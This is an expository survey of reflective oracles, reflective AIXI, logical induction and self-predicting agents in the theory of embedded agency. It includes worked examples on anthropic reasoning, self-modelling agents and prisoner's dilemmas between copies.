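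The paper appeared in June 2016, with Leike as first author and Taylor and Fallenstein as co-authors. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI credits Taylor and Fallenstein with the formalism and Leike with leading its application to the grain of truth problem. Hutter was not an author, but Leike and colleagues cite his list as the source of the problem and thank him and Tom Everitt, a fellow student of Leike's, for comments. Hutter contributed more directly to the main theorem about games, which depends on a paper on Thompson sampling that he co-authored.

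By then Leike had moved to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The institute reposted MIRI's announcement with a note that he had done the research before he arrived (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016). His thesis, which he submitted in Canberra in November 2016, contains the proofs of the results about games.

### How each side described the result

MIRI presented the paper mainly as a contribution to game theory. In its announcement, which Leike helped to draft, MIRI traced the problem to Kalai and Lehrer and said that agents could now reach Nash equilibria "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)". In its July newsletter, MIRI (2016) called the result the first general reduction of game-theoretic reasoning to expected utility maximization.

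Both descriptions are too strong. The Thompson samplers in the main theorem maximize expected utility under one sampled hypothesis at a time. Players who maximize it under their beliefs as a whole may never reach an equilibrium in an unknown game. The players also rely on a shared oracle, so their own faculties are only part of the explanation.

Leike's thesis is about what an agent can learn in a very general environment, and he wrote that its results "culminate" in the solution to the grain of truth problem. The joint paper describes the solution as purely theoretical, but suggests that practical methods might follow because a program can approximate the class.

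The answer to the first of Hutter's three questions is a clear yes, because with a reflective oracle there is an interesting class that contains its own Bayesian agents. The answers to the other two are qualified, because a bad prior can keep two reflective AIXIs from learning minimax strategies, and Thompson samplers can fall into traps.

### MIRI turns to logical induction

MIRI had begun to turn to other work before the joint paper appeared. Bourgon describes 2015 as the "tail end" of the development of reflective oracles. He thought the year's most important advance was probably in *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts one has not worked out, even though they follow from what one knows.

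Soares had argued that an agent inside its world needs a theory of logical uncertainty because it has to reason about an environment it cannot compute. A MIRI researcher made a similar argument in a reply that Open Philanthropy published. He expected any artificial general intelligence to face problems it could not solve by deduction alone, and he thought a theory of how to reason about such problems would make it easier to design systems that people understand. Reflective oracles were of limited help here, because Taylor, Fallenstein and Christiano had found that one can't readily use them to define a logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

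The 2015 advance was to split logical uncertainty into two problems. The first is to respect known logical relations. If a computation can't output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of the two must add up to at most 1. The second is to learn from patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of π should come to expect 3 and 8 equally often, even without a proof. MIRI had an algorithm for each problem, but the two seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant then found a single method, *logical induction*, that solves both. MIRI published it in September 2016 and, in its review of that year, called it possibly its most significant technical result to date.

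A reflective oracle removes an agent's uncertainty about computations. A logical inductor is an ordinary algorithm that instead assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about programs and about its own beliefs, and revises them as it computes. MIRI compares these probabilities to prices in a stock market that no trader can exploit. They may be poor at first, but the inductor learns to predict many facts well before it can prove them. An agent smaller than its world is more like a logical inductor than like an agent with a reflective oracle.

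The researchers also moved on to other work. In August MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would work on a new agenda, led by Taylor, about machine learning systems. Leike went to Google DeepMind, and MIRI (2017) named him a research advisor the following February.

### The return to reflective oracles in 2025

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, revisited the 2016 paper with Leike, Taylor and Hutter, who had not been an author of the original. They did so partly to write out definitions and algorithms that the earlier paper had left implicit. In doing so, they corrected the argument about known games and proved it in full.

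The other purpose was closer to MIRI's original question. Wyeth and colleagues apply reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that has beliefs about both its own policy and its environment, and they see this as a possible route to an embedded version of AIXI. In the same year, Wyeth and Hutter published a separate paper on how AIXI fails as an embedded agent. A team at Google also started from the problem of mutual prediction in developing its own theory of embedded agents. In November, Wyeth and Hutter both lectured on universal induction and AIXI in a programme on the mathematics of AI safety at the University of Sydney.

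### How far the work is a bridge

Through reflective oracles, MIRI's researchers and Hutter's group each contributed ideas to the other's research. Hutter's group gained a class of environments that contains its own ideal agents, which Hutter had doubted was possible. The joint work also gave MIRI's researchers a precise problem to apply their oracle to, and methods for proving that agents learn. The MIRI researchers' 2015 papers had shown that agents with an oracle can be in equilibrium and can model one another, but not that such agents would learn to play an equilibrium in an unknown game.

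The two groups still had different aims, at least in 2016. The joint paper keeps Hutter's separation of agent from environment and keeps reward as the agent's goal. Bourgon had singled out the fact that reflective oracles need no privileged line between agent and environment, but the paper's theorems do not use this feature. Soares's questions about heat, sensors and diamonds are as hard for reflective AIXI as for AIXI. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* makes a broader version of this complaint, that AIXI succeeds by assuming that the true world is among its hypotheses and that it can update on them perfectly, whereas embedded agents have to solve several different problems.

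By 2025 the two groups were closer, because Hutter himself was working on embedded agents. His 2009 list had already included, ranked 19th in importance, the related idea of treating the agent's own actions as random variables, as AIXI treats its percepts.

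## What remains Cartesian in the construction

A reflective oracle lets an agent have hypotheses about agents as powerful as itself, but it does not put the agent fully inside its own world. The one-shot agents of 2015 come closer than reflective AIXI, but they still depend on information that nothing in their world provides.

### What each action would cause

The one-shot agent is a subroutine of the world program $W$, which has no separate channel for actions. But the modeller specifies what each action would cause in the program $W_A$, rather than leaving the agent to work it out from $W$. $W_A$ only has to agree with $W$ about the action the agent actually takes.

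This requirement may leave open what the agent should do. Suppose the world runs the agent's program $A$ twice, as both players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. One modeller writes a $W_A$ that replaces only the first player's action. Defecting is then always better by 1/4, so both players defect. Another modeller, reasoning that both players run the same program, writes a $W_A$ that replaces both actions. Cooperating then yields 3/4 and defecting 1/4, so both cooperate. Both versions match $W$ on the action the agent takes. Fallenstein and colleagues use the first kind, in line with causal decision theory.

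An agent cannot easily work out $W_A$ for itself. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, taking the five has probability zero, so calculating the expected reward given that it takes the five would mean dividing by zero.

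An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it takes the ten by default, but takes the five if it finds a proof of the statement "taking the five yields 5 dollars, and taking the ten yields 0". If there were such a proof, the agent would take the five. The statement would then be true, because the five does yield 5 dollars, and in logic any claim about what follows from taking the ten is true if the agent doesn't take it. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a statement is provable whenever one can prove that its provability implies its truth. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five.

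The one-shot agent avoids this trap because $W_A$ specifies an outcome for each action. But *Embedded Agency* points out that most of the difficulty lies in describing a problem as a world with a hole for the agent.

In Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), each of the sequential agent's hypotheses is an environment. It gives the probability of the next percept after any history and any action, including actions the agent never takes. It does not give the probability of the agent's own action, which is an outside input. MIRI describes AIXI's environment as having a "slot" for the agent, and reflective AIXI's environments have the same slot. When two reflective AIXIs play each other, each has a hypothesis that contains the other's program, but the agent's own action is still an outside input. Even if the opponent is an exact copy, the agent predicts the copy's action and treats its own as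 a free choice, although the same program produces both.

### A policy that nothing can damage

The construction assumes that nothing in the environment can alter the agent's program. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) illustrates what this assumption leaves out with an example he credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up the site of a nuclear disaster, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its processor and make it misbehave. AIXI would never learn to avoid these rooms and would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly.

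Suppose jobs in the corridor give a reward of 0.5. In a hot room, cleaning gives 1 and smashing things gives 0, but radiation makes the robot smash things nine times out of ten, whatever it had decided to do. The robot's history records what it did, so it correctly learns the rewards for cleaning and smashing. Because it always plans to clean, it expects a reward of 1 from each visit and keeps going in, though visits give only 0.1 on average. More experience doesn't correct this expectation.

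Wyeth's explanation is that AIXI plans its own decisions and does not predict them. A reflective oracle doesn't change this. Reflective AIXI could learn that a second robot goes wrong in hot rooms, because that robot is part of its environment, but it would still expect its own plans to succeed.

Wyeth and Hutter have proposed a repair, which Wyeth calls "hardened AIXI" after electronics hardened against radiation. At every step, this agent recalculates which actions it must have chosen in the past and attributes any difference between those choices and what it did to the environment. In the example, it would learn from its history that *deciding* to clean yields a reward of 1 only one time in ten, so it would stay in the corridor. This moves the boundary inward but still leaves a protected part, because the recalculation has to work correctly. Agents that predict their own actions, covered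 in the next section, can learn about such damage without this repair.

### Computation that costs nothing

The agent's computation also has no effect on the world, however much it computes. In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent that tries to crack a box of prizes loses them all if its computation gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI can't handle this game because it can't represent the fact that hardware computes its decisions. With a reflective oracle, the resources that computation requires are even less visible, since a call to the oracle takes a single step however hard the question is.

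Wyeth thinks the example is not a good one. If a program that approximates AIXI on real hardware controls which computations the hardware runs, then starting a computation is one of its actions, and it can learn that some of these actions produce heat. If it has no such control, the game is unfair, because no choice would keep it cool, though it could still learn from similar situations that it was about to heat up. Which case applies depends on where one draws the agent's boundary.

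This is a good reply for an agent that has relevant experience and controls its hardware. But choosing which computations to run is itself a computation and also gives off heat. Someone has to decide how much of that computation is worthwhile, and AIXI's theory assumes that it uses no resources.

Wyeth suggests a stronger version of the game, in which overheating causes the hardware to output decisions the agent did not intend. AIXI would not learn to predict this, for the same reason it would not learn to avoid radiation.

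He also no longer believes the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing power. He had tried to design an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but decided that an agent with so much computing power left little of interest to study. He credits Demski with the point that such an agent would never need a calculator or scratch paper.

### One oracle for every player

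The results about games require all players to use the same reflective oracle. Suppose Alice and Bob have different ones. Only countably many machines use Alice's oracle, so there are infinite sequences of heads and tails that none of them can produce. Bob's oracle may encode such a sequence in its cutoffs, and Bob may play that sequence in repeated matching pennies. Alice then has no hypothesis that matches Bob's policy, so she has no grain of truth about him and the convergence theorems don't apply.

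Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify, but they consider how it might apply to people. People have limited and roughly similar computing power, so their reasoning about what others think they are thinking has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops, but this doesn't explain why it should stop in the same way for everyone.

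The assumption is easier to defend for a single agent, which can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its surroundings. Wyeth and colleagues add that the surroundings do not need to use the oracle. The convergence results should still hold if the true environment is in the class, which includes every computable environment. If Bob ran an ordinary program, Alice could learn to predict him with any reflective oracle.

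### A world that contains the oracle

In the one-shot design, the agent is part of the world and calls the oracle, so the world must contain the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that a machine with the oracle can compute the laws of physics. They suggest imagining the agent inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, which in this case include the oracle.

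They acknowledge in their conference slides that "the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles!" If ordinary programs can simulate the real world, then reflective AIXI, much like AIXI, can learn to predict the world but could not exist in it. Such agents can model one another as equals only in worlds that have an oracle.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which makes this less of an obstacle because a physical computer could run the search for one. But the computer could not determine how accurate its current answers were. According to the slides, real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. Logical induction addresses this kind of uncertainty.

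### Being one of several alike

Reflective AIXI can consider worlds that contain several agents just like itself, so one can ask which of them it would expect to be. Such questions belong to *anthropic reasoning*, which concerns what people should infer from their own existence and their place among other observers.

In one thought experiment, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man, with a black beard. If it lands heads, it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark, and everyone knows the setup. How confident should one of these men be that the coin landed tails?

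Two well-known rules give different answers. The *self-sampling assumption* keeps the probability of each world at one half and divides it equally among the people in that world. The answer is then 1/2 in the dark and rises to 2/3 if the lights come on and the man sees a black beard. The *self-indication assumption* also gives more weight to worlds with more people, so the answer is 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 after he sees a black beard.

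For reflective Solomonoff induction, the answer depends on the lengths of the hypotheses. Suppose it takes $\ell$ bits to describe the setup and one more bit to give the result of the coin toss. If the coin landed heads, it takes another bit to specify which man's percepts the predictor is receiving. The weights are

$$2^{-(\ell+1)}\ \text{(tails)}, \qquad 2^{-(\ell+2)}\ \text{(heads, black)}, \qquad 2^{-(\ell+2)}\ \text{(heads, white)}$$

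After normalization, these are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Seeing a black beard eliminates the last hypothesis and raises the probability of tails to 2/3. Both answers agree with the self-sampling assumption.

The calculation assumes that the shortest way to write each hypothesis is to describe a world and then specify a place in it. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it. The calculation also assumes that the two rooms are equally easy to specify. In general they won't be, and observers in places that are easier to describe will get more weight. The only observers who count are those whose entire history of percepts matches the predictor's.

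The same assumptions remove one odd consequence of the self-sampling assumption. Suppose Eve knows that she is the first woman, and that if she has a child, billions of people will follow. Under self-sampling, being among the first two of billions would be a remarkable coincidence, so she can be almost certain that she won't conceive. The reflective predictor needs the same number of bits to specify Eve's place in the world whether or not billions of people come later, so her chance of conceiving stays at the ordinary biological rate.

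Decisions are more troublesome if the later people can't tell that they aren't the first. Suppose an agent can press a button for a reward of 1. If the agent is the original, pressing the button also has a 50% chance of creating a billion copies, in which case the original loses 10. The copies wake up with the same memories and the same button, but pressing it only gives them the reward. Pressing is worthwhile if the agent's probability of being the original is below 1/5.

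Suppose specifying any one copy takes 26 more bits than specifying the original. If the original presses the button, the billion copies together have about 15 times the original's weight in the world where they exist. Counting the equally likely world without copies, the agent has about a 12% chance of being the original, so it should press. If the original does not press, copies exist only in a world where something overrides its choice. If describing that override takes another 10 bits, the agent is over 99% likely to be the original, so it should not press.

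Both answers are self-consistent, and the choice of reflective oracle can determine which one the agent follows. The agent considers what pressing the button would cause, but not how its policy affects the lengths of its hypotheses.

Amnesia is harder to describe, because reflective AIXI's forecasts depend on its complete history, which nothing in the environment can edit. One workaround is an environment that stops using the original agent's actions and instead runs a second reflective AIXI with altered memories. At the end, it gives the original agent the second one's rewards. This environment is in the class, since a machine with the oracle can run reflective AIXI. However, it represents forgetting as replacement by another agent.

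### Problems that reflective oracles leave untouched

*Embedded Agency* divides the theory of embedded agents into four connected problems: how to make decisions, how to model a world larger than oneself, how to build trustworthy successors, and how to keep one's own parts from working against one another. It discusses reflective oracles under the second problem, as an answer to paradoxes of self-reference. In its example, the builders of an unfinished road will see a map of it and build the road to prove the map wrong. No definite map can be right, but a reflective oracle can randomize. The paper also says that agents based on these oracles have "several major limitations".

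Reflective AIXI remains Cartesian in part because it does not need a model smaller than the world. It can work out every consequence of an exact model, so it has no use for a rough one. People think about tables and chairs rather than atoms, and switch to more detailed models when they need to. The two kinds of model may contradict each other, and something a person values may not appear in the more detailed one.

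Kusum's results on partial patterns remove part of this difficulty for prediction. For example, a learner may see a series of inputs and have to predict a label for each. It learns the labels if they follow a computable rule, even if an adversary chooses the inputs in a way that no machine could reproduce. If the rule gives a range of probabilities and takes 50 bits to describe, on average at most about 1,700 forecasts will ever be more than 0.1 outside that range, ignoring a constant that is the same for every rule. But the learner still needs an oracle and unlimited computing power, and the result does not cover choosing actions.

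Like AIXI, reflective AIXI also has no action that changes its own program. Suppose someone offers a prize to any robot that first rewrites its program to guarantee that it will keep a promise. An ordinary robot could do this, but reflective AIXI could not.

A real agent that improves itself also has to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict in detail. *Embedded Agency* compares this to visiting a new city, where one might plan the driving route but not every step on foot. An agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs doesn't face this problem, because if it knows which optimal policy its future self will follow, it can predict every action.

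The last of the four problems is that parts of an agent may have their own goals. An agent trying to save the world might set up a subsystem to make money, and the subsystem might propose plans that make money but destroy the world. Reflective AIXI's reasoning has no subsystems that could do this.

Wyeth responds that MIRI's researchers have set a very high standard. A complete theory of agents with limited computing power would have to be something like a recipe for the best program for any machine, and even an approximate version would seem to solve artificial intelligence in practice. He prefers to ask first how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act. Some problems, such as radiation damage, seem unrelated to limits on computation.

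Fallenstein and colleagues gave a similar reason for their work in 2015. Real agents have limited computing power and lack a clean boundary with their surroundings. Studying ideal agents without such a boundary might show which features of real systems come from each cause.

Wyeth acknowledges that a theory of embedded agents with unlimited computing power might be a "theory of nothing", because any agent inside a world with limited computing power must be limited too. One could instead study agents as their computing power grows, but the result might depend on how fast the computing power of their surroundings grows.

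### The case for reflective AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter view reflective AIXI more favourably than *Embedded Agency* does, calling it an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness". Their main reason is that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can approximate reflective AIXI, with an action ready whenever it is stopped and choices that approach the ideal the longer it runs. Nobody has shown that AIXI can be approximated this way without allowing a small loss of reward.

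This is an advantage only in theory, because the search for the oracle is far too slow to use.

Their other reason is that reflective AIXI's own actions are no harder to compute than the environments it considers. AIXI's actions come from outside its hypothesis class, so a theory in which AIXI tries to predict them has to allow for the worst possible sequence of actions. A machine with a reflective oracle can compute the probabilities of actions as easily as those of percepts, so it can learn to predict its own behaviour, although reflective AIXI does not do so.

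Wyeth and Hutter compare this with a more radical proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who in 2012 described an agent that is only bits on the tape of the machine that runs the world. This removes the boundary completely, and Wyeth and Hutter agree that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness. But they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. *Embedded Agency* objects instead that the proposal measures an agent's intelligence from the viewpoint of a designer outside the world who chooses which agent to put there.

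Wyeth and Hutter consider unlimited computing power the serious limitation of reflective AIXI. It leaves unclear how the agent would treat *recursive self-improvement*, in which an agent improves its own ability to improve itself. Reflective AIXI already plans perfectly given its beliefs, so a faster processor or a better algorithm would not help it.

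## Agents that learn to predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI plans its actions instead of predicting them. Several researchers have tried treating actions as data that the agent must predict along with its percepts. Such an agent can learn about its own faults and use its own choice as evidence about other agents that resemble it.

### Solomonoff induction on the whole history

A history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ alternates between actions and percepts. AIXI's hypotheses receive the actions as input and predict only the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct alternative, *joint AIXI*, which applies ordinary Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence. It predicts the next percept by conditioning the Solomonoff mixture on the history and the latest action, then plans with these predictions as AIXI does.

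In AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts well, but in joint AIXI it also gains weight by predicting actions well. For example, an agent might give two hypotheses equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses a lever with probability 0.9, and pressing brings a reward. Under the second, it presses with probability 0.1, and pressing brings nothing. AIXI would assign probability 0.5 to getting a reward if it presses. Joint AIXI would count the press itself as evidence for the first hypothesis and assign probability 0.9. An agent that rates actions by what they are evidence for follows *evidential decision theory*.

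Joint AIXI's actions are uncomputable, like AIXI's, so the process generating its history is outside its hypothesis class and the usual convergence theorem does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

In their test environment, each action is a single bit, and the percept is a reward equal to that bit. AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever the actions are, because a short program computes it. But Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved a theorem in 2011 about sequences in which each even bit copies the odd bit before it, and it implies that the joint predictor never converges to the rule for some infinite sequence of actions. The probability that the joint predictor assigns to the whole sequence of percepts falls to zero, while the probability that AIXI's mixture assigns stays above a positive constant.

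Normalizing the forecasts partly repairs the problem. Suppose the predictor gives the correct percept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, with 0.3 missing because some programs stop. Dividing both by their sum, 0.7, raises the first probability to about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalized predictor learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, for any sequence of actions, as long as the percepts keep coming. So on the adversary's sequence, the original predictor stops giving the wrong percept significant probability, but it keeps giving too much to the history ending.

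Wyeth and Hutter think this repair is unlikely to extend to random environments, though the question is open. They also don't know how joint AIXI would behave in practice, because the agent chooses its own actions and may never choose a sequence that causes the failure.

### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced *Self-AIXI*, which keeps two separate mixtures. The mixture $\xi$ covers environments and learns from percepts. The mixture $\zeta$ covers policies and learns from the agent's own actions. The agent looks only one action ahead:

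$$a_t \in \arg\max_a\, Q_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t},a)$$

Here $Q_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t},a)$ is the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

This can grow into long-range planning. At first $\zeta$ may predict aimless behaviour, and the agent picks the action that is best if such behaviour follows. Once $\zeta$ has learned that the agent always chooses this way, it predicts future actions that are each planned one step ahead, so choosing the best action now adds a second step. Further learning adds a third, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues compare this to MuZero, a game-playing program that trains its policy to imitate the results of its own short searches.

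The process works only if $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy was in the class that $\zeta$ covers, but did not give a class for which this is true. This is the grain of truth problem again, applied to the agent's own policy instead of an opponent's.

A reflective oracle solves this problem. The class of policies that machines with the oracle can follow contains a mixture that dominates every policy in the class, as we saw for known games. Self-AIXI's policy is also in the class, because a machine with the oracle can make Self-AIXI's one-step choices. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor proved this in 2025, and Meulemans and colleagues obtained a similar result at about the same time.

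Catt and colleagues needed a second assumption to show that Self-AIXI approaches optimal behaviour. It concerns the gap between the best possible value and the value that the self-model predicts. From some time on, the expected gap after any action must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the expected gap after the action the agent takes, where $1+\alpha < 1/\gamma$.

For γ = 0.9, the ratio has to stay below 1.11. Since the future counts only 0.9 times as much as the present, today's gap is then smaller than tomorrow's by a constant factor, tomorrow's is smaller than the next day's by the same factor, and so on forever. No gap can exceed 1, so today's must be close to zero. Wyeth finds the assumption about the ratio "inscrutable" and says it essentially assumes the conclusion.

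### Sink or swim

Wyeth gives an example where the second assumption fails, and credits it to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent wants to move from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

Suppose staying on the first island gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Jumping in takes one step and gives no reward, after which swimming gives 1 per step forever and sinking gives 0. With γ = 0.9, jumping in and swimming is worth 0.9, compared with 0.5 for staying, so the agent should jump. But if its self-model gives only a 40% chance that it will swim, jumping seems to be worth only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the agent stays. It would choose to swim if it were in the water, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

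If the self-model predicts that the agent will keep staying, the gap after staying is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The gap after jumping is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the ratio is 1.5, well above the limit of 1.11.

Reflective AIXI would jump, because it plans the swimming itself and doesn't doubt that it will carry out the plan. For the same reason, it would keep walking into rooms where radiation makes it misbehave. Wyeth sees a trade-off, since an agent that can learn to distrust its future actions may also distrust them when it shouldn't.

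Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can occur even with simplicity weights. For any fixed number $k$ of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a universal machine for which a $k$-step planner never approaches behaviour that is optimal under its own beliefs, even though those beliefs include the truth. This result disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that their assumption holds for all reasonable classes.

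Looking two steps ahead would be enough to cross this strait. If the crossing took ten strokes, with a chance to sink at each one, the agent would need to look further ahead. Meulemans and colleagues show that even without the second assumption, an agent approaches the best policy for its beliefs if its planning horizon grows without limit.

### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth's own proposal, *self-reflective AIXI*, plans one step ahead like Self-AIXI but uses a single mixture over whole histories like joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the histories that machines with a shared reflective oracle can produce. Such a machine can also follow the agent's policy, so the agent's own history is among these hypotheses. The worst case that Wyeth and Hutter had to consider for joint AIXI no longer arises, and the agent learns to predict both its actions and its percepts.

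Let $\rho$ be the joint mixture, and let $\xi\zeta$ be the distribution that uses one mixture, $\zeta$, for every action and a separate mixture, $\xi$, for every percept. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, $\rho$ and $\xi\zeta$ agree up to a constant factor.

1. A machine with the oracle can produce $\xi\zeta$, so $\rho$ gives it a positive weight. Hence $\rho(h) \ge c_1\,\xi\zeta(h)$ for every history $h$.
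2. A machine with the oracle can also produce $\rho$'s forecasts for percepts alone. These forecasts define an environment, which has a positive weight in $\xi$. In the same way, $\rho$'s forecasts for actions define a policy with a positive weight in $\zeta$. Multiplying the two inequalities gives $\xi\zeta(h) \ge c_2\,\rho(h)$.

The second step fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction because its forecasts may lie outside its own hypothesis class. With the oracle, an agent that starts with separate mixtures can learn that its actions carry information about the world, and one that starts with a joint mixture can learn that they don't. Wyeth concludes that the two choices differ only in initial bias.

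That bias can still affect decisions. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are tiny, the two agents can disagree completely about what would follow from an action they almost never take, and the islander's decision depends on this kind of forecast.

The joint history records what the agent did, which may differ from what it decided to do. In the radiation example, self-reflective AIXI learns to predict that it will smash things in a hot room, so it stays in the corridor.

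Wyeth states conditions under which this works in general. Machines with the oracle must be able to compute the environment, the agent's policy and the process that corrupts its actions. The corruption must also give every action at least some fixed chance of occurring. The agent's estimates of the value of each action then approach the true values, and its choices become nearly the best available, given how it will actually behave later. Wyeth admits that this fixed chance makes the agent explore without having to choose to. Such exploration would solve the islander's problem too, because the islander would sometimes fall in, swim across, and learn to trust itself.

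Self-reflective AIXI does not correct for every kind of corruption. If two of its actions are always swapped on the way to its motors, it selects the action it wants to happen, and the other one happens. Wyeth thinks this choice is fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action we want when we have control, but it would make a robot with crossed wires do the wrong thing every time. Hardened AIXI, the repair described in the previous section, can handle this case.

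### The broken convergence theorem

Wyeth also wanted to show that self-reflective AIXI behaves like AIXI when nothing interferes with its actions. If the agent knew the true environment and its own policy exactly, choosing the best next action at every step would make its behavior optimal overall. He stated a theorem extending this to an agent that is almost certain of both, in a deterministic environment. He has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The proof assumes that the agent's value estimates are accurate even for actions it would not take, but these estimates can be too low.

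In the two-islands example, suppose the agent gives 99% of its belief to a hypothesis in which it stays on the island but would swim if it were ever in the water. Almost all the rest goes to a hypothesis in which it jumps and sinks. To evaluate jumping, the agent conditions on having jumped. This eliminates the first hypothesis, so nearly all the weight moves to the second, and jumping looks fatal. The agent therefore stays, as the first hypothesis predicts, so its belief about itself is correct even though its behaviour is far from optimal. Raising the 99% to 99.9999% makes no difference if the remaining belief is divided in the same proportions.

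Wyeth suggests that cooperative oracles, which choose among reflective oracles by Pareto optimality, might repair the theorem. He also asks what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became almost certain of its next action. It would avoid the division by zero that arises in the five-and-ten problem, because the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. But its forecasts for all other actions would depend on hypotheses it considers nearly impossible.

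### Beliefs about whole universes

In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues developed a larger theory of self-predicting agents. They define a *universe* as a probability distribution over complete histories of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent as well as its surroundings. An *embedded Bayesian agent* has beliefs about which universe it is in and updates them on both its actions and its percepts.

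The agent's own action can change its forecasts in two ways. Within each universe, the action may cause a different percept. The action also shifts the agent's belief toward universes in which it was likely to take that action. One version of the agent uses these forecasts, but not its self-model, to plan over an unlimited future. It would therefore swim to the other island, but it also assumes that it will carry out its plans. Other versions plan $k$ steps ahead and use the self-model after that.

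Beliefs are *coupled* if knowing the agent's policy would provide information about its environment. For a universe that combines a policy $\pi$ with an environment $\nu$, Meulemans and colleagues measure the *degree of functional similarity* by

$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Suppose an agent thinks that it and its opponent will either both cooperate or both defect, with equal probability. Each of these universes has a weight of 1/2, while the product of the separate weights is 1/4, so $S$ is one bit. If $S$ is zero for every universe, an embedded Bayesian agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one.

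Simplicity weights favour similar agents. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated ones take about 2,000, but two copies take only slightly more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that simplicity weights are coupled for every choice of universal machine, and that $S$ has no upper limit. They also show that, on average over universes drawn from the prior, the joint mixture predicts at least as well as separate mixtures based on the same prior. It may do worse in a particular universe where the agents are unlike each other.

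This is consistent with Wyeth's constant factor. Some hypotheses in a separate environment mixture use the agent's past actions as evidence about the other agents, so even an agent with separate mixtures can eventually learn that the others are the same kind of agent as itself.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In the version Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

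A causal agent treats the copy's action as independent of its own. If the copy cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. Defecting is better by 1 for every $p$, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

A self-predicting agent may give the copy a different probability of cooperating for each of its own actions. Let this probability be $x$ if the agent cooperates and $y$ if it defects. Cooperating is worth $2x$ and defecting is worth $1+2y$, so the agent cooperates when

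$$x - y > \tfrac12$$

If the agent is certain that it and its copy will make the same choice, then $x=1$ and $y=0$. The agent expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and so does the copy. If the agent instead assigns probability $c$ to facing a copy that chooses as it does, and otherwise expects an opponent whose choice is unrelated to its own, then $x-y=c$, and it cooperates if $c$ is above one half.

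Even if the agent knows that its opponent runs the same program, it has reason to cooperate only if its own action is evidence of what that program chooses. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what its program chose. If the agent has no idea whether the program cooperates or defects, its own action is strong evidence, so $x-y$ is about 0.96 and the agent cooperates.

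Now suppose the agent has become 99.9% sure that the program cooperates. If the agent defected, the most likely explanation would be a slip that the copy probably would not make. So $x$ is about 0.99 and $y$ is about 0.90, and defecting looks better. In this case, the agent loses its reason to cooperate as it learns to predict its own actions.

Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated game in which the agents consider only deterministic policies, so slips cannot happen. The two agents are identical but do not know it, and they care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to playing against a copy of itself and 1 − α to playing against an opponent whose policy is drawn independently from the same prior.

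Both start with the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same choice. Every matching round is evidence that they are copies. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in the first $k$ rounds if its opponent does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of facing a copy is

$$c = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

The agents cooperate once $c$ is above one half. For example, let $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let α be 0.2. Then $c$ is 0.33 after one round, 0.45 after two and 0.56 after three, so the agents defect three times and then cooperate forever. But if $m_k$ never falls below 0.1 and α is 0.05, $c$ stays below 0.35 and they defect forever.

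The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because a universe with two copies of the same agent is much simpler to describe than one with two different agents.

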